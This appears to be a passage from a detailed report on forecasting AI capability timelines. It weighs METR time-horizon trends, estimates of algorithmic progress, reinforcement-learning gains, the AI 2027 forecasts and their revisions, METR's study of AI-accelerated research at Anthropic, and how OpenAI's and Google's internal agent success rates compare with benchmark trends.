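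The result would change much more if AI systems did the research themselves. Better AI would then supply more research labour, which would produce better AI, and progress could speed up without extra compute. The model excludes this software-only feedback loop by assumption, so its forecasts apply only until such a loop starts.

In another appendix, γ shrinks as compute grows, to account for the levelling off among the largest Llama and Qwen models. This fits the data slightly better (R² of 0.972). Each doubling of the time horizon then needs a larger increase in compute than the last, so more of the growth has to happen after the slowdown, and the delay for a one-week time horizon rises from two years to seven. That delay now seems very pessimistic, since Mythos Preview was already within 1.3 doublings of a 40-hour week in March 2026.

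The choice to count all R&D compute is easier to defend, because GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run.

### If better methods don't need more compute

The model's most important assumption is that algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does. Suppose training compute had been growing fourfold a year and better methods had been adding another 3.5-fold. If methods kept improving at that rate, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by only about 26%, and the target ten doublings away would take 85 months to reach, compared with 112 in the model. It would take 80 months if methods improved tenfold a year, and 95 if they improved 1.6-fold.

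The forecast depends on how fast methods improve and whether they would keep improving at that rate without more compute. Researchers disagree widely about both.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to published systems and found that the training compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running open models also fell about threefold a year, after dividing out the decline in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, lists both figures next to a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The halving times are eight, seven and a half and six months respectively. The agreement provides less support than it appears to, because the first figure measures the compute needed to train a model and the second measures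 the price of running one.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate from their own model that better methods increased effective compute 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. With a γ of 0.454, effective compute must grow about 14-fold a year for the time horizon to double every seven months. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, and they attribute the rest to better methods.

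Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a central estimate of sixfold. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and modelled it as

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here b rises as methods improve, and among leading models it rose by 0.297 a year. The average k across three generations of Llama was 0.168, so the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Because k is in the exponent, small differences in it have large effects. The factor is four with the k from Llama 2 (0.20) and twenty with the k from Llama 3.1 (0.12). Across all the families, it ranges from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

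MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate, but it measures how quickly later developers can match a capability that someone has already reached. Despite the title, its overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a new model can learn from an older one's output. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. The rate of catching up is therefore weak evidence of how fast the best models will improve.

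Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of this work and estimates that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. It also gives a reason to doubt this estimate. At that rate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their designs don't seem different enough to explain so large a gain.

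### Data, scale and algorithmic progress

Better training data could explain part of the gap. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published in September 2026, trained small models on every combination of the publicly known methods and the public text collections of 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold over the whole period, and better methods cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, well short of the 44-fold product of the two.

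The experiment may understate progress at the frontier, since its largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a thirty-thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Many later inventions mainly keep very large training runs from failing, so they don't help small ones. But careful data filtering probably helps small models more than big ones. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach also found a modest rate, about 1.6-fold a year, when data and model size stay fixed.

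In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examine how the gains from better methods change with scale. They removed well-known improvements from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together, including the change of basic design, had reduced it by a factor of 7.9. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had attributed a factor of 22,000 to better methods between 2012 and 2023.

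Most of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues made the models bigger. They compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTMs and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. When they extended this trend to the training runs of 2023, the advantage reached 352-fold. A better balance between model size and data, which also matters more at scale, contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

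If this is right, much of what looks like steady invention came from using a few inventions with more and more compute. A company that stopped scaling up would lose that part of its algorithmic progress even if its researchers were as productive as before. This is separate support for the proportionality in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, because when a method's advantage grows as a power of compute, its growth rate is proportional to that of compute, even if experiments find nothing new.

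*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough training compute to use them. Automated researchers could then develop many better algorithms and still have to wait for more compute before capability improved.

There is little evidence for this at the scales that matter. The transformers in the experiment had at most 29 million parameters, about 1/6,000 as many as GPT-3, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for changes in how performance scales and concluded that they were negligible, but it used published results, which are poorly suited to finding such changes. Epoch AI also points out that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

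The table converts each yearly gain into the time in which the compute (or cost) for a given capability halves.

| Source | What it estimates | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | small models, public methods and data | 1.57-fold | 18 months |
| Gundlach | methods only, at fixed data and size | 1.6-fold | 18 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | methods, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
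| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | training on text, published models | 3-fold | 8 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | cost of running open models | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | effect on the time horizon | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues | effect on combined benchmark scores | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI | best guess, all training included | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
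| MIRI | catching up with existing models | 20-fold | 2.8 months |

The low figures come mostly from controlled experiments on small models, and the high ones from comparing finished products, which include better data and any other changes between releases. Both could be correct, but a forecaster who needs a single number for a slowdown can't just average them, because the gains from data might continue without more compute while the gains from scale would not.

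### Reinforcement learning as a one-off gain

Since 2024 the time horizon has doubled roughly every three to four months, but the growth of compute has not sped up to match. That contradicts a fixed ratio between the two growth rates, unless something raised the time horizon temporarily. The usual candidate is reinforcement learning, which taught models to reason at length before answering.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that this source of progress is nearly exhausted. His paper *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier Sonnet model it was probably built from. The reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher on a set of hard mathematics problems, but only 6 points higher when both models wrote answers of the same length. The other 28 points came from letting the reasoning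 model write up to 30 times as much. On three benchmarks, longer answers accounted for 63% to 92% of the gain.

Longer answers take more computing power every time someone uses the model. Whitfill and colleagues' compute figures exclude inference (the computing used to run a model), so their forecasting model cannot represent gains from longer answers.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* looks at training. Charts that OpenAI published for o1 suggest that 100 times more inference raises the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, and that the same improvement would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Developers could afford such increases because they had started with almost no reinforcement learning. The table shows how each tenfold increase affects the total cost of training, counting the initial training on text as 1.

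| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 9% |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2-fold |

Grok 4 seems to have reached the end of the second row in July 2025. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning had grown about a millionfold by November 2025 while at most doubling the cost of training, and that the next millionfold increase would cost a million times as much. He expected another jump or two in reasoning ability before cheap growth ended.

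Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but considers the 10,000-fold figure unreliable, because it comes from a few points on charts whose horizontal axis originally had no numbers. Newer training methods have shown slopes more than twice as steep, though in much smaller experiments. The cost of long answers also falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (word fragments) of output to solve 27% of a difficult mathematics benchmark. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year, although that doesn't make the next improvement any easier to find.

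Even a temporary speed-up brings the forecast date forward permanently. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that two years of doubling every three and a half months makes the time horizon about ten times longer than the old trend would have. The difference is about 3.4 doublings, or two years of progress at the old pace. If growth then returns to one doubling every seven months, every later target is reached two years earlier than the old trend implied.

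### What 2026 has shown so far

If the gains were a one-off, progress should have started to slow in 2026, but there is little sign of that so far. GPT-6 Astra leads the ECI with a score of 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. GPT-5 scored 150 thirteen months earlier, so the best score has risen by about 15 points a year, the same pace Epoch had measured since April 2024. The doubling time in METR's November update is about 110 days, still far shorter than the earlier seven months.

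The timing of the earlier speed-up also fits poorly with Ord's account. Ho and colleagues found that the yearly rise in their capability score nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units, five months before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. But the date is uncertain, and their method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

The 80% time horizon shows one sign of a slowdown. A reader commenting on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that this horizon rose quickly while reinforcement learning was expanding and seemed to return to its earlier slope after o3. Mythos Preview then doubled the record, but the post's forecast of a slower pace by 2027 could still come true.

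## AI 2027 and METR's study of Anthropic: the trend if AI speeds up its own development

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker left out the feedback loop in which AI does the research that improves AI. The AI Futures Project built its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, around that loop. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that most of the gain came from AI. Such a speed-up can shorten a forecast from decades to a few years, but the size of the effect depends on a number that nobody has measured well.

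### Why each doubling might be quicker than the last

The feedback loop fits into the equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithmic progress, where A is the gain from better methods and β the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that their combined research effort grows as A^φ, so φ measures how much better methods improve the researchers themselves. With a fixed amount of compute,

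growth rate of A ∝ A^(φ − β)

If φ is smaller than β, the AI researchers improve more slowly than ideas become harder to find, and progress slows. If φ is larger, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. The time falls by 10% with each doubling if φ exceeds β by 0.15, and by 5% if it exceeds β by 0.075.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's account of its later model, describes the same balance in terms of "research taste", or skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. If the AI's research taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find, each advance can speed up the next. Otherwise the acceleration fades until more compute is available.

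Another argument for superexponential growth doesn't depend on automated research. According to the same account, some AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which would mean an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the trend must become superexponential at some point. The usual reason for expecting this, given in Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks lasting weeks should also manage tasks lasting months.

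Suppose, for example, that a model makes one mistake an hour and notices 90% of its mistakes, so one goes unnoticed every ten hours. If it learns to notice 95%, one goes unnoticed every twenty hours, and at 97.5%, every forty. The first doubling of the interval between unnoticed mistakes takes five percentage points, the second takes two and a half, and another two and a half would make the interval infinite. A model that gained percentage points at a steady pace would reach 100% by a definite date. But the last mistakes may be the hardest to notice. If halving the share of missed mistakes always takes the same time, the interval grows exponentially and never becomes infinite.

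So the infinite-horizon argument concerns where the curve ends. It doesn't show that the curve has started to bend, or how sharply it will.

### Infinitely many doublings in 40 months

Suppose the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. Then

time for n doublings = d × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is less than 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the total approaches d / (1 − r). If the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, r is 0.9 and infinitely many doublings fit into 4 / 0.1 = 40 months. They take 80 months if each is 5% shorter, and 200 months, or nearly 17 years, if each is 2% shorter.

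This is a stronger assumption than Kurzweil's. He assumed the doubling time falls by the same percentage every year, so it never reaches zero. Here the doubling time falls by the same percentage with every doubling, and because the doublings come faster and faster, it reaches zero on a fixed date.

The table shows how many months it takes to get from a time horizon of 16 hours to various targets if the first doubling takes four months.

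| Target | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 5% shorter | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 28 | 24 | 21 |
| 1,000 years of work | 68 | 46 | 33 |
| Tasks of any length | never | 80 | 40 |

The choice of curve changes the forecast date for AI that can do month-long tasks by about two months. It matters much more if human-level AI means an AI that can do tasks of any length, because the rate at which doubling times shorten then determines whether the forecast gives a date at all.

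### What the past record allows

METR's original data can't settle the shortening rate. GPT-2 came out 74 months before o3, and the time horizon doubled 11.7 times between them. A curve with any rate of shortening can pass through both points if the doubling time at the end is chosen to match. The time left until the horizon becomes infinite, counted from o3's release in April 2025, is then

74 months / (r^(−11.7) − 1)

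| Shortening per doubling | First doubling after o3 | Time horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.3 months | never |
| 2% | 5.6 months | 2048 |
| 5% | 4.5 months | late 2032 |
| 10% | 3.0 months | late 2027 |

The models in between give only weak evidence about the amount of shortening. GPT-4 came out 25 months before o3. The curve with no shortening passes GPT-4's measured time horizon 28 months before o3, and the curve with 10% shortening passes it 18 months before. That counts somewhat against 10%, but METR's confidence interval for GPT-4 is wide enough that the 18 months could be 24.

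Later measurements point the other way. Claude Mythos Preview's measured time horizon of 16 hours, eleven months after o3, lies between the curves for 5% and 10%. If its true horizon was 32 hours, the 10% curve fits well and the horizon becomes infinite about a year from now. If it was 8 hours, the best rate is between 2% and 5%, which gives a date between 2032 and 2048. A twofold error in one measurement, at a level where METR's tasks are barely adequate, can move the date by more than a decade. The data may not follow any of these curves, since two straight lines with a kink in 2024 fit about as well.

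### The AI 2027 model and its critics

*AI 2027* describes AI systems taking over all coding at an AI company and then developing into superintelligence within 2027. Its timelines model extended the trend in METR's time horizon to the arrival of a "superhuman coder", allowed for AI speeding up research along the way, and gave median arrival dates in 2027 and 2028. In a large share of the model's simulations, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last.

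In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of its main objections was that the superexponential curve largely determined the model's date in advance, so the date depended very little on how capable AI already was. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at one hour or a thousandth of a second.

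titotal also found that the curve fitted the past badly when run backwards. The arithmetic above shows why. If the next doubling after o3 took four months and each was 10% shorter than the last, the 11.7 doublings before it should have taken 97 months, but they took 74. To match the record, the next doubling would have to take three months instead of four.

The forecasters accepted part of the criticism. They fixed an error in how the model phased in the speed-up from AI research. Their published chart also showed a simplified version of the model's curve. One of the scenario's authors apologised for this in a reply to the forum user tdko, in *tdko's shortform*, and thought it reasonable for people to judge them by the chart. The same author agreed that progress seemed slower than in *AI 2027*, but maintained that GPT-5's result did not strongly contradict the model's central superexponential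 path. This is true, but the result is also consistent with a constant doubling time.

The authors did not fully trust their model. Eli Lifland, one of them, had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder, while the model's estimate was December 2028.

### Dates that moved by years in both directions

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model. The new one still starts from METR's time horizon, but the horizon now depends on effective compute, so the trend slows if chips, money or staff grow more slowly and speeds up if AI automates research. Users can choose superexponential, exponential or slower growth. With median settings, the new model forecast a superhuman coder in 2032, compared with 2027 to 2028 in the old model.

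This shift of three to five years came mainly from a better description of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The forecasters say these modelling changes affected their views more than the new data did. METR's statistical interval for its forecast was about two years wide, so the choice of model mattered more than the uncertainty METR could calculate.

Much of the shift has since reversed. The forecasts below are for different milestones. An Automated Coder can replace a company's programmers. A Superhuman AI Researcher, which normally comes later, also makes the company's human researchers obsolete.

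| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | superhuman coder | 2027 to 2028 |
| December 2025 | superhuman coder | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder (Kokotajlo) | mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (Kokotajlo) | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (all authors) | likely in 2027 |

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the project. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give several reasons for the change in April. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and he lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. The horizon would reach one working year in autumn 2029 if it doubled every four months from the record at the time, 1.5 hours. His median was more than a year earlier,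 presumably because he expects growth to speed up.

By August the forecasters had become less satisfied with the time horizon as a measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They also said that disagreement about superexponential growth could lead to "vastly different predictions". Their preferred alternative extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them 1.5 times as fast, the extra speed is 0.5, and the method estimates how long this extra takes to double. This avoids the question of whether the required time horizon is infinite, but it is still a doubling-time forecast, and the forecaster still has to choose the target.

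In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was running at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* described. Later data raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the events the scenario sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

Five days after METR's study came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They calculated that, if METR was right, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of their original scenario. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but they doubted that any would change the conclusion.

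### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They saw unreleased models' benchmark scores, along with figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, although the companies supply access and free use of their models.

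The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Epoch's combined benchmark score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the yearly rise at about 15 points before and about 29 after. It also reports that the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about how difficult the test questions are.

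METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the staff on the project concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times, and some of the team disagreed with the conclusion.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It is much less sure how much AI contributed. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues used that number in their forecast.

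AI still helps mostly by assisting human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Employees gave much higher figures for themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

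Both numbers could be true if AI speeds up only part of the work. If it speeds up a share s 12-fold and leaves the rest alone, the whole takes 1 − s + s/12 of the original time, which is one half when s is about 55%. Even if AI did that 55% infinitely fast, the company would be only 2.2 times as fast, because the other 45% would take just as long as before. Further acceleration would have to come from automating the rest. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles over the next twelve months, but its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in the latest one.

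Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the specific support for ruling out compute. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes would show competitors how to go faster. He also agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

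### Other explanations for the speed-up

Claude Mythos alone could have made the trend look faster. If one model family adds 14 points to the index and growth otherwise stays at 15 points a year, the index rises 29 points that year and 15 the next. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers this a valid reading of Anthropic's public models, but thinks the unreleased ones rule it out because they continue along the steeper line. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October 2026. They are useful evidence, but three models from four months can't show how long the steeper line will last.

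Other measures of Mythos were less dramatic. On Anthropic's index, it represented about six months of progress in 2.2 months, but Todd reports outside estimates that put it on trend on Epoch's index. A reader replying to Todd pointed out that both charts use Anthropic's data and that one only converts the scores to Epoch's scale, so the two results do not come from independent tests. A post titled *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* converted the same jump into 2.9 doublings of the time horizon, from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 to 87 hours for Mythos. METR later measured roughly 16 hours, though its tasks could not have confirmed a figure as high as 87. The post also considers whether Anthropic used an unusually large amount of compute, which would make the jump hard to repeat, or tuned the model to its internal benchmarks.

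Anthropic may also have been catching up. A company that starts behind can grow faster than the leaders only until it reaches them, as happened with the compute used for language models before 2020. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually low, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. When models from all developers are included, METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The best public score on Epoch's index has continued to rise at about its old pace.

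The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have suggested growth in spending and other inputs as another possible explanation. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can also spend more on experiments, staff and data. For example, if growth in Anthropic's research staff rose from 50% to 125% a year, the growth rate would double on a logarithmic scale. If staff were the main input to research, the pace of progress could then double without any help from AI. METR also looked at hiring and data, but it hasn't published enough evidence for others to work out how much each factor contributed.

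Spending also complicates the 80% that METR attributes to AI. A company can get more research from the same model by running more copies, but it has to pay for the computing they use. If the acceleration came from running many more copies, AI would still have caused it, but spending would have to keep growing to sustain it. The budget and chip limits that slow the growth of training compute would then slow this acceleration as well. Only improvements in the models themselves would escape those limits, and METR's public estimate does not distinguish the effect of better models from the effect of more copies.

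An earlier guess gives another reason for caution. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that AI would double the pace of research inside companies once its time horizon reached about six months. METR found such a doubling when the longest published time horizons were still measured in hours. Either much less capable AI is enough to double the pace of research, or something else caused much of the speed-up. The index also consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google fall far short of the *AI 2027* curve.

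None of these explanations accounts for everything METR reports, and several could be true together. The study is good evidence that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen faster since late 2025. The evidence that AI caused most of the rise is weaker and consists largely of METR's judgement about data that outsiders can't see.

### Extending the acceleration for twenty years

A lasting speed-up brings a distant date forward much more than a temporary one. Suppose a target is ten years away at the old pace. One year at 1.9 times that pace, then a return to normal, brings it forward by about eleven months. If the faster pace lasts, the target is 5.3 years away, with a range of 3.6 to 6.7 years using METR's confidence interval and 3.4 to 9.1 years using the wider range from its alternative assumptions.

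If the pace also keeps increasing, the date can move closer still, but the record of the increase is very short. A forecaster who discards the older data because growth has sped up gets a more current rate but has much less evidence for it. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a rough idea of how much this increases the error. For a forecast twenty years ahead, the bracket that multiplies the yearly noise was 86.7 with six yearly changes. With only one it is 420, which makes the typical error in the forecast level more than twice as large.

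The pace of Epoch's index had already nearly doubled in April 2024. If we combine that with METR's finding for Anthropic, the pace nearly doubled twice in eighteen months. If it kept doubling every eighteen months, then after twenty years the time horizon, which now doubles about every 110 days, would be doubling every 15 minutes. The two speed-ups may not even have the same cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links the earlier one to new training methods, while METR attributes most of the present one to AI's help with research.

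A forecaster who projects a constant rate assumes only that existing conditions will continue, but one who projects an accelerating rate must assume that they will keep improving, with each gain in AI research outweighing the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Moore's yearly doubling held for about fifteen years before it slowed, while the doubled pace at Anthropic had lasted one year when METR measured it. During that year, Anthropic's chief executive publicly called on the industry to slow down.

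Forecasters who take self-improvement seriously give very wide ranges. In December 2025 Lifland gave full coding automation a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 10% chance of coming after 2085. The middle 80% of his distribution spans almost 58 years, though half the probability falls within seven years of the forecast.

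## Task lengths measured inside OpenAI and Google: does the benchmark trend describe real work?

Every date for human-level AI based on METR's time horizon assumes that METR's tasks are a fair sample of the work such an AI would have to do. Until autumn 2026, people outside the AI companies had little evidence of whether they are. OpenAI and then Google have since published how often their own agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, mostly by writing and running code) complete the work their staff give them. The agents do far worse on this work than METR's benchmark would suggest. How much that changes a long-range forecast depends on whether the agents are improving more slowly on this work than on the benchmark.

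### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI first described its method in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long each would have taken a person, whereas METR timed people on most of its original tasks.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published on 18 November, estimates that the agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI describes the successes as tasks the agents completed on their own. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so their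 figures do not form one series.

Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for inference and serving (the systems that run finished models for users). A Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

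The kind of work seems to affect the success rate more than the length of the task does. In October, the success rate was 11 percentage points lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour tasks, but it differed by 54 points between monitoring and inference code. Under METR's logistic formula, a 54-point gap corresponds to making a task about 40 times longer, assuming the monitoring and inference tasks take people about equally long.

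A rise in the overall success rate can therefore come from a change in what researchers delegate, as OpenAI cautions. If a fifth of all tasks are monitoring and the rest are inference code, the rates above give an overall success rate of 36%. Doubling the share of monitoring would raise it to 47% with no improvement in the agents. The overall rate can also understate improvement, because people who trust the agents more may give them harder work. OpenAI found in September that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks.

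### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used these data to argue that the benchmark charts are badly misleading. He found that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Google's figure comes from a chart it released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers only one period, so it cannot show growth. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards because some tasks were ambiguous or impossible and some failures came from faulty tools.

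For comparison, Naam estimated the 80% time horizon that METR's benchmark would imply for current models, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). His estimates were roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure, and roughly six hours, 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

Part of the 33-fold gap comes from the extrapolation. Claude Mythos Preview's measured 80% time horizon, just over three hours, is only about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. But that comparison probably understates the gap, because the agents OpenAI used in October were several months newer than Mythos Preview.

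Familiarity with the work could explain much of the rest, since METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for people who already know its code, this difference alone would shrink a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam acknowledges that METR knew about this problem and that the *AI 2027* forecasters expected real tasks to be harder than the benchmark.

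A constant gap delays the date only modestly. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which take 18 months at the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update, or just under three years at the older seven-month pace. A factor of 100 adds only about two years at the faster rate. Naam makes the same point, so his case for a much later date depends on his claim that the gap is widening. He finds that between June and October, the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicted.

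### Fast growth at one success rate, slow growth at another

OpenAI's figures imply faster growth at a 23% success rate. In March its agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The task length at which they succeed 23% of the time must therefore have more than doubled in seven months.

METR's formula gives rough estimates for other success rates. The table is based on the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 hours and 5.7 hours) and a logistic curve drawn through the two points for each month.

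| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

OpenAI's version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article. By Naam's rule of thumb, that implies 1.9 doublings of the time horizon in seven months. On OpenAI's real tasks, the task length at 35% success also went through about 1.9 doublings, but the length at 80% success went through only 0.4. So Naam appears to be right that the gap between the benchmark and real work is widening at 80% success, though at 35% real work has roughly kept pace.

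The growth rates differ because the agents improved most on long tasks, which flattened the curve. In March, doubling the length of a task halved the odds of success, but in October it cut them by only 37%. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern on METR's benchmark. The Decoder reported that it set a record at 50% success but did about as well as older models at 80%.

The bottom row of the table is also the least reliable, because it estimates performance on tasks lasting minutes from success rates on tasks lasting hours. If the agents had succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the estimated task length for 80% success would have been 24 minutes, and the doubling time would have been under eight months. This slightly worse result would have made progress at 80% look more than twice as fast. The October estimate of 16 minutes matches Naam's figure partly by luck,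 because only his includes an upward adjustment.

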